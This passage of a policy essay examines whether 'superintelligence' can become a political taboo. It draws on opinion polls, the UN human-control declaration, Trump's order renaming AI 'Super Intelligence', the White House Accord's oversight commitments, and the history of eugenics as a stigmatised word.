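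The word may also narrow the gap between the parties. Data for Progress found that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans favoured the bill's proposals, a gap of 9 points. In the Politico poll, 58% of people on the left and 44% on the right supported a pause, a gap of 14 points. When the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked simply whether AI was developing too fast, about three-quarters of Democrats said yes, compared with only about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). These polls sorted people into parties in different ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

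### What a respondent has in mind

Two people who oppose superintelligence may be picturing different things. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the film *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. A taboo that draws its line at superintelligence might not protect his job, since self-driving trucks don't need to be superintelligent.

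In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. Many people evidently worry about both, because 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But a taboo aimed at machines that escape control would address the main fear of the 33%, not the 52%.

These polls also cannot show that people would condemn their own country. A respondent gives up nothing by opposing "companies" in general. Slightly fewer than half of Americans in the AP-NORC poll called competing with China highly important, and some opponents of superintelligence might change their minds if they heard a Chinese laboratory was about to build it. In the surveys on nuclear weapons, Americans' preference for conventional weapons also depended on the circumstances.

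Like those surveys, the AI polls record people's private opinions and not what they expect of each other, though publishing a result can change those expectations. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls "common knowledge" of the threat essential to preventing it. The campaign may mean only that more people should know about the danger, but the claim is also right in the technical sense, in which everyone knows about the danger, knows that everyone else knows, and so on.

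### One weekend in November

Several of the industry's critics were already calling for action when Wang wrote on 22 November that superintelligence was arriving, and Common Dreams collected their demands. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders wanted both, plus a national moratorium on data centres. Fithian, the Berkeley statistician, wanted to stop the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, supported a temporary worldwide pause on frontier research. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein saw "no risk superintelligence is coming" and instead feared the people who control the technology.

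These people broadly agree about who is behaving badly, but they would stop different things. Fithian's rule would forbid the next ordinary chatbot if a company trained a new frontier model for it, while a ban on superintelligence alone probably wouldn't.

The Statement on Superintelligence is stronger evidence of agreement on wording than of agreement on which machines to ban. Its signatories, who include Bannon, Rice and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed a sentence that the Future of Life Institute had given them, and they described different machines when they explained why. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore objected to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising, which he said was what big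 companies meant by superintelligence, so he would want to ban some chatbots that Moore could accept.

British support for a ban also crosses party lines. Stan lists John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith among those who asked Burnham to support a ban. ControlAI counts more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters of its campaign. In Persuasion, Miotti more cautiously describes them as calling for binding limits "up to a ban", so a lawmaker could be counted as a supporter without wanting superintelligence banned.

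### Human control at the United Nations

Governments more often talk about human control. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, as Aguirre recounts in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). The next day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the French and Finnish presidents pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

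China had used similar language earlier. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was much narrower, but it covered a particular decision, so an official would know if somebody proposed handing that decision to a machine.

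The public also supports keeping AI under human control, and no other line has such wide support among people who didn't draft it together. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans, including majorities of both parties, thought it extremely or very important for their government to do this.

The trouble with calling for human control is that hardly anyone would oppose it. Altman, who runs a company that hopes to build superintelligence, says people must remain in control. The phrase also doesn't specify which humans. A government that uses AI to spy on its citizens has the system under human control, and so does a company whose AI carries out every order from its chief executive. Two governments could sign the same declaration, each thinking that only the other needed to change.

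Aguirre welcomed the mood at the UN but asked for more definite measures: licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". These demands did not include the prohibition on superintelligence that his institute had called for in the Statement, launched eleven months earlier. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council that week. They asked for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, none of which would ban any kind of AI development.

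### Who gives up least

Each of these proposals would be cheaper for some people than for others.

| Proposal | Who would probably give up least |
|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence | Companies whose products clearly fall short of it, and politicians who don't want to restrict AI that voters already use |
| Keep AI under human control | Governments, which could build very powerful systems as long as officials commanded them |
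| Ban recursive self-improvement | Companies that have automated little of their research, and countries without a leading AI company |
| Stop training new frontier models | Companies that already have a good model to sell |
| Agree on tests and disclosure | Large companies, which can afford the paperwork and may help to write the tests |

People may have honest reasons for choosing a line that suits them. Finland and Norway have no company near the frontier, so they would lose little from a strict rule, but they would also have little power to stop an American or Chinese system that went wrong. Still, a line that spares its sponsor is harder to present as the obvious one.

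### "Super Intelligence" with capital letters

The American government has meanwhile adopted the campaigners' word as a term of praise. Trump told the UN that "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, he asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 responded, and 65% preferred "super".

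On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term, "Super Intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the term means exactly what American law already called artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* notes that this legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A program that recommends films would therefore count as Super Intelligence. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, but it doesn't specify whether the proposal will be made public.

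On the same day Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised four layers of oversight:

- controls to monitor what models can do and to stop them hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
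- an independent committee of the board

The accord puts no level of ability off limits. Its promise about hacking comes closest to drawing a line, but that promise concerns a company's precautions. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies would set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and that the oversight committee should meet by 31 January 2027.

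Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to keep America ahead in the technology. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force will consider whether laboratories should have to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. It will also study the harm that too much regulation might do.

The term "superintelligence" has only partly entered diplomacy. The United States and China agreed to discuss the dangers, but they use different names for the subject. After Trump met Xi in September, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

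### Disgrace and praise

Companies were praising superintelligence before Trump did. Miotti quotes Altman describing OpenAI as a superintelligence research company "before anything else", and Meta put the word in its laboratory's name. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, says in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* that developers have "every interest" in such labels, which he considers marketing.

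Even a widely praised word can become taboo. In the early twentieth century, scientists and politicians in several countries were proud to support eugenics, and American state fairs gave medals to families judged to have good heredity. After the Nazis' crimes, the word became a disgrace, and in 1954 the London journal *Annals of Eugenics* changed its name to *Annals of Human Genetics*. But this reversal followed an enormous atrocity, whereas campaigners want people to recoil from superintelligence before it has harmed anyone.

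A term this broad is also hard to use as an accusation. If "Super Intelligence" includes spam filters, saying that a company is building superintelligence doesn't single it out. Common Dreams felt it necessary to explain that Wang wasn't using Trump's term. Pollsters will have the same problem, since a respondent who hears "superintelligence" without a definition may now think the question is about AI in general.

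Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, doubts that the new usage will stick. But Trump said in late November that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule could be challenged on free-speech grounds.

So far, critics have scorned people who use the phrase, not people who build the technology. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman and a critic of Trump, said he would "immediately disregard" anything from anyone who endorsed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. This stigma is partisan, so campaigners could lose the cross-party support they had. Data for Progress published its poll about two weeks before Trump announced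 the new name. If it asked the same question today, some Republicans might take the question as a proposal to ban something their president had just praised.
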